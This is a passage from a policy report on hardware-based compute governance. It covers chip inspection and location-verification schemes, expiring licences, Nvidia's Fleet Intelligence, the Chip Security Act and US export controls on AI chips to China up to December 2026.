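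Distributed training threatens the first condition, because a developer could combine many clusters that were each small enough to be legal. Wider chip ownership threatens the second. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett argues that the amount outside them matters more than the share. If the world has ten times as many chips and the untracked share falls by half, there are still five times as many untracked chips. Those chips might be enough for a large secret training run even if nearly all computing power were tracked.

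The two trends make each other worse. Distributed training is a greater threat when there are more untracked chips to combine, and untracked chips are more useful when developers can link them over ordinary connections. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may have no sales records. States might also stockpile chips before a ban took effect. Barnett considers both trends difficult to reverse, because a government would have to find chips that had already spread, and researchers can't unlearn a published training method.

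Barnett considers several responses to distributed training. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lower the number of chips that anyone may own without monitoring. Lowering the chip limit would mean inspecting many more sites. Internet providers could look for unusual flows of data between clusters, though a skilled operator might hide them. Intelligence agencies could also search for secret projects.

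Other measures would slow the spread of chips. Barnett recommends that governments find out who holds existing chips, act against smuggling, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. New chips could be designed to work only if they report their location. Small users could rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. A ban would probably also have to restrict research into distributed training, but this restriction would be hard to enforce because leading companies and small groups are still publishing such research.

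The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but offers little on its timing. Barnett doesn't estimate how many untracked chips would be too many, and says that nobody knows. Governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett argues for acting early. The same uncertainty makes the claim hard to test, because neither continued success in finding large sites nor a few more training runs over the internet would show how much time is left.

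How much monitoring is needed also depends on the policy. A ban would need rival states to be confident that nobody was training a dangerous model in secret, so even one hidden run could defeat it. Barnett accepts that such close monitoring matters less for laws that rely on liability or company safety reports, which can still do some good if they miss a few developers. The proposal to favour renting chips over buying them would make chips easier to find, but it would reveal training runs only if cloud providers had to watch for and report them. The American rule of November 2026 doesn't require that, even for Chinese customers.

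## What were AI chips supposed to report or enforce, and how soon?

Cloud providers usually can't see which model a customer is training, and a company that owns its chips has no provider watching it. Several researchers therefore proposed building monitoring or controls into the chips themselves. Some of their designs would only record what a chip had done or where it was. Others would slow the chip down or stop it unless its owner had permission.

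### Shavit's inspection system

Shavit designed a system for two parties who don't trust each other, such as a government and a company, or two rival states. One owns the chips and wants to show that it has followed the rules on training. The other wants proof, but the owner won't hand over its models, data or code.

The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls its basic functions, would produce the evidence. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the model's parameters, and that piece changes after every training step. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the piece to ordinary storage and compute a hash of it, a short code that works as a fingerprint because in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware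 can change. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in fake parameters just beforehand.

An inspector can learn almost nothing from one hash, so the owner would also keep a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model from various points in the run. Training is nearly deterministic, so the true transcript should lead to the parameters in the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the inspector would choose a few short stretches, retrain from the saved model at the start of each, and compare the result with the saved model at the end. The match can only be approximate, because small hardware effects make the results of even identical runs differ.

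Both parties would do this on a cluster they trusted, with no connection to the outside. The inspector could then learn whether the run broke a rule without seeing the data. The rule might limit total compute, ban certain training data, or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Inspectors would also need a directory of every AI chip and its owner, since an owner could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips nobody knew about. Shavit thought this was feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 could make such chips. Monitors would count the chips there, follow them through packaging and shipping, and update the directory when owners sold or lost them.

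Shavit did not say when the system could be ready, and the transcript check was one of the hardest open problems. Other researchers had developed similar checks so that developers could prove they had trained a model, but later work found ways to fool these checks. Shavit's system would face a stronger cheat, who has the true transcript and might spend more on forging a false one than the original run cost. One defence is to make the owner log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what the snapshots will contain. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data does not exist beforehand. This limitation has become more important since 2023, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

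The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit expected owners to exempt some of their chips until someone solved that problem, and the system could guarantee nothing about the exempted chips.

### How many chips to inspect

Ideally, chips would send in their records over a network. But Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors would examine a random sample in person, confirming each serial number, reading the hashes and looking for signs of tampering. They need to find only one of the chips used in a forbidden run to expose it.

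Suppose that a tenth of an owner's chips took part and that each of them holds a snapshot. A randomly chosen chip then has a 90% chance of being innocent. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is:

1 − (1 − share of chips in the run)ˢ

If 10% of an owner's chips were used in the run, the chance that a random sample of 44 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%. The total number of chips hardly affects this result, so 44 inspections would be enough for an owner with 10,000 chips or a million. But the number of inspections needed rises quickly as the share of chips used in the run falls.

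| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Inspections for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

Shavit's examples assume an average of one snapshot every ten days, so about 5% of the chips in a 30-day run would have none. Because of these gaps, inspectors would need 47 inspections instead of 44 if a tenth of the chips took part in the run. A snapshot from before the run reached the legal limit proves nothing, so Shavit calculated the odds only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors could allow for this by testing for half the limit they want to enforce.

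Shavit also estimated how many inspections worldwide monitoring would require. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would require roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

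Under the same assumptions, catching runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would take only about 2,300 inspections a year, but catching runs of 10²³ FLOP would take about 23 million, or more than two for every chip in the world. The method therefore suits the largest runs. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a capability to a sixth in a year, inspectors need to do about six times as many inspections to keep catching the runs that produce it.

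### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export controls raise the narrower question of whether a chip is in a country where it may not lawfully be. Satellite navigation is a poor way to find out, because data centres tend to block the signals and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended measuring how long messages take to travel to and from the chip instead.

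A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows that the reply came from that chip. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates:

Maximum distance = half the round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, or within 1,000 km if the message went by fibre. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because no message can travel faster than light. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved server and outside a forbidden country. Using several servers can narrow the area.

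An owner might beat the fibre limit by using radio or satellite links. No signal can beat the vacuum limit, but IAPS found in informal tests that many chips in their declared locations would fail it, perhaps more than half, because internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. In one example, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

Checking which country a chip is in gets harder when another country is close by, because the chip has to reply faster. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, a server in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. A server in Gdansk, Poland, would need one in under 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad in Russia, about 100 km away.

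The server receives no information about what the chip is computing and little about a chip that is switched off or disconnected, though a long silence would be a reason to investigate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that the method gives limited information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it to decide where to send human inspectors or request a video tour.

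The secret key is another weakness, because someone who extracted it from a chip could put it in a different device in an approved country and use that device to answer the server's challenges. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

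### Licences that run out

A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. CNAS proposed this in January 2024, as did *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the research organisation RAND. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out a simple version in detail.

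In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file containing a chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts up, the chip looks for a licence that carries its own identification number, a genuine signature and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
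2. If there is no such licence, the chip shows an error message and does no computing.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. If a regulator discovered that chips had gone missing, or that a new model was very dangerous, it could stop issuing licences and wait for the old ones to run out.

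How long a regulator would have to wait for a chip's licence to run out depends partly on the chip's memory. To stop owners from using a licence twice, the chip has to record each one in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie suggested a type of memory that might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of continuous use. With 20 spare bits, the figure is about three months. Owners could also save up licences, so Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof that a chip had used its old ones before issuing more.

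A thief who stole the regulator's secret key could issue false licences. To guard against this, Petrie suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If any two of three regulators had to sign, one stolen key would not be enough to issue a licence, and no single regulator could approve or refuse one. If all three had to sign, each would have a veto. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), mentions joint approval as a way for several parties to share control over chips. Rival states that shared control this way would have to accept that foreign officials could help shut down their data centres.

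These licences cover a chip's working time, not a particular training run. An owner with a valid licence could use the chip for a forbidden model, and the regulator would need other evidence to detect this. Petrie chose this limit because an on-off control would be quicker to build than one that distinguishes between kinds of work.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A more precise licence could limit the number of FLOP, the unit used in compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to count FLOP.

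The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that H100 chips already have for operations, memory use and network traffic, as RAND researchers suggested. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them.

Petrie's 2025 design would instead spread thousands of small security blocks across a new chip. Each block would check for a valid licence and disable an essential part of the chip if it found none, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating a single component. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design's weakness is that no single protective shell surrounds the blocks, because they are spread over the chip's surface.

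Another design puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the processor would disable the AI chip if it detected an attempt to open the case. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who got past it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the processor would slow the chip.

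### Limits on networking

Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so a regulator could restrict those connections without slowing the chips themselves. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a limit on how many chips can communicate at high speed, and the exporter could adjust that limit later. A buyer could then use the chips for smaller jobs but not join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. According to IAPS, the RAND researchers also suggested reducing connection speeds. Another option, mentioned in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, is to sell chips in fixed sets.

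The limit would have to be strict. Shavit gives the connection speed of an H100 as 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 0.2 seconds at the H100's speed and about 3 seconds at the gaming card's, which would be a serious delay if it happened after every training step. But if low-communication training exchanged data only once every 100 steps, the delay at the gaming card's speed would average 0.03 seconds per step, less than for ordinary training on H100s. This calculation leaves out the communication needed within each step when chips share the pieces of one model, but it suggests that a limit strict enough in early 2024 could soon be too loose.

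### What could be ready, and when

Researchers gave very different timescales for these mechanisms, mainly because some would run on existing chips and others needed new hardware.

| Hardware | Source | What could be ready | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Petrie, April 2024 | Licences | 12 months at best |
| Existing chips | IAPS, 2024 | Location checks | "in the near future" |
| Existing chips | CNAS, December 2024 | Country-level location checks | "implementable immediately" |
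| Existing chips | Avellar, July 2026 | Location checks | About a year |
| New chips | CNAS, January 2024 | Hardened security for on-chip controls | 18 months to 4 years |
| New chips | Petrie, April 2024 | More secure licences | 2 to 4 years |
| New data-centre equipment | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025 | Checks on AI development and use | "within a few years" |

Petrie's estimate of 12 months was a best case, which assumed chips that reject altered or outdated firmware and have some secure memory. Nvidia's documents suggested that the H100 met these conditions, though they didn't show how much secure memory was free. Petrie thought developers might have a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Owners of chips already in use would still have to install the new firmware, and Petrie suggested making their warranties or future purchases depend on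 it.

Location checks required less of the chip, but someone had to set up trusted servers in the right places. IAPS estimated that this would cost less than $1 million, including several years of maintenance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the feature that lets a chip prove its identity was successfully demonstrated on H100s. IAPS had expected the checks soon, and two years later Avellar estimated that they would take about a year. Both estimates count from whenever someone decides to start, so the later one does not show that the engineering went wrong. By 2026, money and staff were part of the problem. Avellar describes BIS as short of funding and modern technology, and recommends methods that exporters or independent auditors could carry out.

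CNAS wanted the US government to encourage the leading chip companies to build controls into new chips by promising them better access to export markets. It also recommended a federal working group and prizes for finding security flaws. The controls would arrive in stages, first firmware licences on exported chips, then chips that show when they have been tampered with, and finally chips that resist tampering. CNAS expected development and deployment to take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

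Even four years of successful work would not have put secure chips into most data centres. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, CNAS allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If companies had started in January 2024, the chips would have reached that level between mid-2029 and early 2032. The strong claim, that chips in ordinary use would reliably enforce rules by about the start of 2028, therefore goes beyond what CNAS predicted. Petrie's range of two to four years adds little independent support, because it comes from the CNAS report.

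The Oxford Martin scheme needs new equipment and a separate data centre that each side has checked. The data centre would do a similar job to Shavit's trusted cluster.

### Holding out against a state

CNAS distinguished three kinds of adversarial chip owner. *Minimally adversarial* owners, such as most American technology companies, spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. *Covertly adversarial* owners, such as a front company that smuggles chips, spend much more but still don't want to be caught. *Openly adversarial* owners, such as a hostile state, have large resources and don't mind being caught.

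Petrie's firmware licences were meant mainly to make cheating expensive. An attack that needed delicate work on each chip might succeed on a few but would be hard to repeat on thousands. IAPS similarly thought that timing checks would deter most smugglers, especially if regulators also had a chip registry, but that technically advanced opponents could still manipulate the checks.

The *flex HEGs memo* aimed much higher, for controls that even sophisticated physical tampering could not practically get around. It rated the necessary components between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness and set a target of at least 7. On the version of this scale in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, technologies at levels 2 and 3 are plausible but have no working prototype, while those at levels 4 to 6 need engineering but no basic research. In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms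 for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which drew on a workshop of hardware security researchers, still described protection against state-level attackers as an open research problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't need to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard is more realistic, and Shavit's system also relies on it. It works against an owner who fears discovery and has to let inspectors in, but it offers much less protection against a state that has smuggled chips into a secret site or is willing to break an agreement openly.

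## Which of these hardware mechanisms are in use?

By December 2026, many data centres were using software that reports a chip's identity, condition and rough location, a kind of hardware mechanism described earlier in research papers. Nvidia calls its version Fleet Intelligence. Proposals that would limit what a chip can do, such as expiring licences, were still designs or early research.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
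|---|---|
| Software that reports a chip's location | Deployed; voluntary for most customers, but Nvidia requires it for some foreign cloud providers |
| Signed proof of a chip's identity and firmware | Deployed on Nvidia's newer chips; mostly voluntary |
| Visits to check that exported chips are still in place | Deployed by Nvidia |
| Location checks timed by independent servers | Piloted, with prototypes on H100s |
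| Recognising chips by their physical differences | Piloted in small tests |
| Registry of all AI chips | Only researched |
| Licences that expire | Only researched |
| Counters that limit a chip's total FLOP | Only researched |
| Snapshots for checking a training run | Only researched |
| Built-in limits on connections between chips | Only researched |
| Remote shut-off | Only researched |
| Approval of a training run by several parties | Only researched |

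American law did not yet require any of these mechanisms, but a bill on location checks was close to passing.

### Nvidia's location software

In May 2025, as members of Congress prepared a bill on chip tracking, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology needed for tracking, and independent experts agreed. According to TrendForce's summary of the Reuters report, Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips for security reasons.

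Nvidia announced its software that December, describing it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to watch for overheating, wasted power and failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but the company confirmed to journalists that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had already demonstrated this in private, according to the hardware news site Wccftech.

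The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia says the data covers power, temperature, memory errors, faults in the connections between chips, and how busy each chip is. The agent's documentation, which Nvidia (2026) published with its code, also lists processor, disk and network use. According to Nvidia, the agent collects only data about the machines, so it can't show which model a customer is training. The usage figures resemble those researchers have used to tell AI training from other work, though Nvidia doesn't offer the tool for that purpose.

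Nvidia's system estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* also mentions configuration data, and reports that the system does not use satellite navigation. The more the system relies on configuration data, the more easily an owner could fool it, because configuration data is much easier to fake than a short delay.

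A separate check, called attestation, tests whether a chip is genuine. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the results with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia server compares the results with the expected values, once a day or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence covers three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation works only on the last two. A large number of older chips can therefore report to the system without being verified as genuine. Hopper probably has the necessary hardware, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the H100 as already able to produce signed reports of this kind.

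Customers see the results on an online dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, they log in with an Nvidia account and choose a team for which their administrator has enabled the service. Nvidia runs the system that receives the data and also collects anonymous information about faults from all users. The US government gets access through BIS audits, in which a customer can use the tool to show which chips it has and where they are. Nvidia's documents do not describe a live feed to the government.

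Fleet Intelligence's agent reports on a chip but is read-only, so it can't slow the chip down, stop it or change its settings. The chip still works if its owner removes the agent.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to hire a chief compliance officer. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expected the changes to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore in particular. The announcement's paragraph on Fleet Intelligence sets no deadline or penalty.

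The announcement came three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reports that he was preparing for questions about how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, and one Singapore company, Megaspeed, was already under investigation. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, says that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". This contrasts sharply with the claim of "no evidence" 19 months earlier. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that industry and government had to work together.

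Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and that the number was rising. xAI's Colossus site alone had twice that many in March 2025, so most AI chips are still outside the system. The new requirement also doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign buyers that aren't cloud providers. Its effect on smuggling depends on the audits. A company that secretly resells chips won't install the agent on them, but an auditor could notice that the dashboard shows fewer chips than the company bought.

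### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to add location verification to their AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, this draft excluded consumer hardware and did not require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

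The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for the exported AI chips it covers. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, as long as it allowed reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Periodic visits to the buyer's site would count, so Commerce could meet the requirement without any new function in the chips.

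Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. The bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it could spread existing location software but would not force companies to invent tamper-resistant chips.

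In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), which appears to have removed the last obstacle in the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the text of the defence bill was expected within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. The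 Commerce Department would then have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

BIS had no general rule on location checks. The closest equivalent is Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, a company policy that supports BIS audits. In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* still treated a mandate as a choice for policymakers. It recommended that BIS first let companies try different methods and then require whichever worked best.

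CSET judged the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred timed signals to and from the chips, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concluded that this would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it warned that location checks have significant shortcomings, which had received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wanted an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, because the company that sells the chips also runs the system that checks them.

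### The arguments over tracking and shut-off

The chip industry opposed the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted the technology proven at global scale before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, called this a catch-22, because nobody could prove the technology at that scale without deploying it. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop".

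Other opponents doubted that tracking would do much good even if it worked. Hoefer argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that it would create new security weaknesses and impose large costs on trusted American companies, while doing little to stop smuggling. Hoefer preferred better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers, and diplomacy with the countries that chips pass through. In October 2026, Nvidia still described the diversion of controlled products as "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

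The cost argument is weak for simple location checks, since Nvidia gives its software away and IAPS estimated that a server network would cost less than $1 million. The argument is stronger for new hardware, which takes years to design, and for inspections that send people to sites around the world.

Remote shut-off caused a sharper dispute. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied having built any backdoors, which are hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system. It also publicly opposed remote shut-off functions,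 arguing that hackers and hostile states could use them too.

When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The software can estimate which country a chip is in, but this doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement, because the software is a separate program that customers choose to install. Nvidia had to word the statement carefully because some members of Congress wanted proof that it could find its chips, while Chinese officials wanted proof that it could not control them.

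China and other countries that import chips have reason to object to a shut-off function. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that it would concentrate control over essential infrastructure in a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States. International nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the states they inspect and can't turn off a reactor from abroad. Several governments could share control of the shut-off function, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

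Supporters of stronger controls want more than reporting. Since 2025, Foster has wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence, which TrendForce describes as technically harder than tracking. In November 2026, he planned to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The Chip Security Act requires much less.

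### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) is the most systematic assessment of readiness. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, and some appear at more than one step because they have easier and harder versions. It uses "hardware-level" broadly, so the list includes inspections and billing records.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, recognising types of job when customers cooperate, power monitoring, trade data analysis, physical inspections, cutting off cloud customers, export controls, reporting of training compute |
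| Near-term | Checks on cloud customers, location software, chip registries, attestation using existing commercial features, external limits on cluster size, controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, attestation that resists a hostile state, tamper-proof monitoring processors, licences enforced by hardware, shut-off functions |
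| Speculative | Approval of training runs by several parties, networking limits built into chips |

The mechanisms in the top row work without a new function in the chip. The paper also found that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty between rival states, such as counting FLOP on the chip and proving how a model was trained, were among the least mature.

These ratings are based on a review of published work, not hardware tests, and reflect the more cautious view when sources disagree. The rating for location software is already out of date in one respect, because the paper defines a mechanism as deployable once functional prototypes or production systems exist, and Fleet Intelligence is now a production system. But the rating refers to timing checks by trusted servers, which are stronger than anything Nvidia has publicly described.

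Attestation has a similar gap between commercial and regulatory use. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from each other and from the operator, but they don't protect the chip from its owner. According to the paper, the features also could not yet cover a job that used several chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands.

Tamper resistance is the main technical problem for any mechanism that restricts a chip's owner. Researchers have already published attacks that break some of the chip protections these mechanisms would depend on. According to the April paper, it is also doubtful that Petrie's security blocks can stay so small once designers add defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

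When the adversary is a state, according to the paper, a compromised supply chain is a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because someone who inserted a weakness during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Inspectors checking a few chips for physical tampering might not find such a weakness.

Networking limits have made little progress for a different reason. BIS once asked for comments on a proposal to limit connections outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Training methods that need less communication between chips have since made it less clear what such a limit would achieve. The April paper found no published analysis of what speed limit would block a leading training run while still allowing other scientific computing.

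### Engineering or political will

If engineering had been the obstacle, serious attempts to build these mechanisms should have failed or taken much longer than the researchers expected. Companies should have produced working versions soon after they had a reason to if the obstacle was a lack of will.

The evidence suggests that location software was held back mostly by a lack of will. Nvidia had demonstrated its software privately by December 2025, three months before its trade association called such tracking potentially infeasible. Nvidia released the software generally about five months after the announcement, which fits the estimates from Petrie and Avellar of about a year for software on existing chips. The requirement for foreign neoclouds came during a smuggling scandal, days before Huang faced Congress, and Nvidia announced no technical breakthrough that had made it possible.

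Congressman Foster's account supports the same conclusion. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered questions about technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". This is weaker evidence than the release dates, because it comes from one lawmaker who supports the bill. Foster said the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

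The industry's objection that the technology was untested still has some merit. Fleet Intelligence works for customers who install it willingly, and in October 2026 Nvidia would not say directly whether it could be used to prevent smuggling. Nobody has shown publicly that it would work against an owner who was trying to deceive it. The researchers were right that the software could be ready quickly, but how much smuggling it will catch is still unknown.

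For licences that expire, the record doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Petrie thought that a simple version for existing chips might take 12 months at best, yet 32 months later no chip company had publicly tried to build one. The April paper compares the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. This suggests that companies and governments could have developed a licence for cooperative owners but chose not to. But the protection a licence would need to withstand a determined state doesn't exist yet, so CNAS's conditional estimate for hardened chips remains untested.

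Engineering problems are a much bigger reason why checks on training runs are not in use. Shavit's system still lacks a transcript check that is both efficient and provably secure. A 2024 law requiring such checks could not have produced them by 2026, although more research money might have brought them closer. The April paper recommends funding on-chip FLOP counters, proof of training, tamper-proof monitoring processors and hardware-enforced licences.

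Foster's planned licensing bill could provide better evidence. If Congress passed it and chip companies produced working licences within a year or two, the earlier delay would look like a choice. If the companies made a serious effort and outside attackers kept breaking what they built, the engineering objections would look much stronger.

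## Did export controls keep restricted buyers from using advanced chips?

Sastry and colleagues argued that because chips are physical objects, they are easier to withhold than data or algorithms. The American export controls on China are the largest test of this idea so far.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. BIS later said the controls together were meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The rule covered chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC made in Taiwan.

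A chip needed a licence if it reached both a total processing performance of 4,800, BIS's measure of speed, and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections, so Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Slower chips could also need one if they had a high performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to make re-export to China harder.

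Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

| Chip | Score | Connection speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | 16,000 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H800 | 16,000 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |

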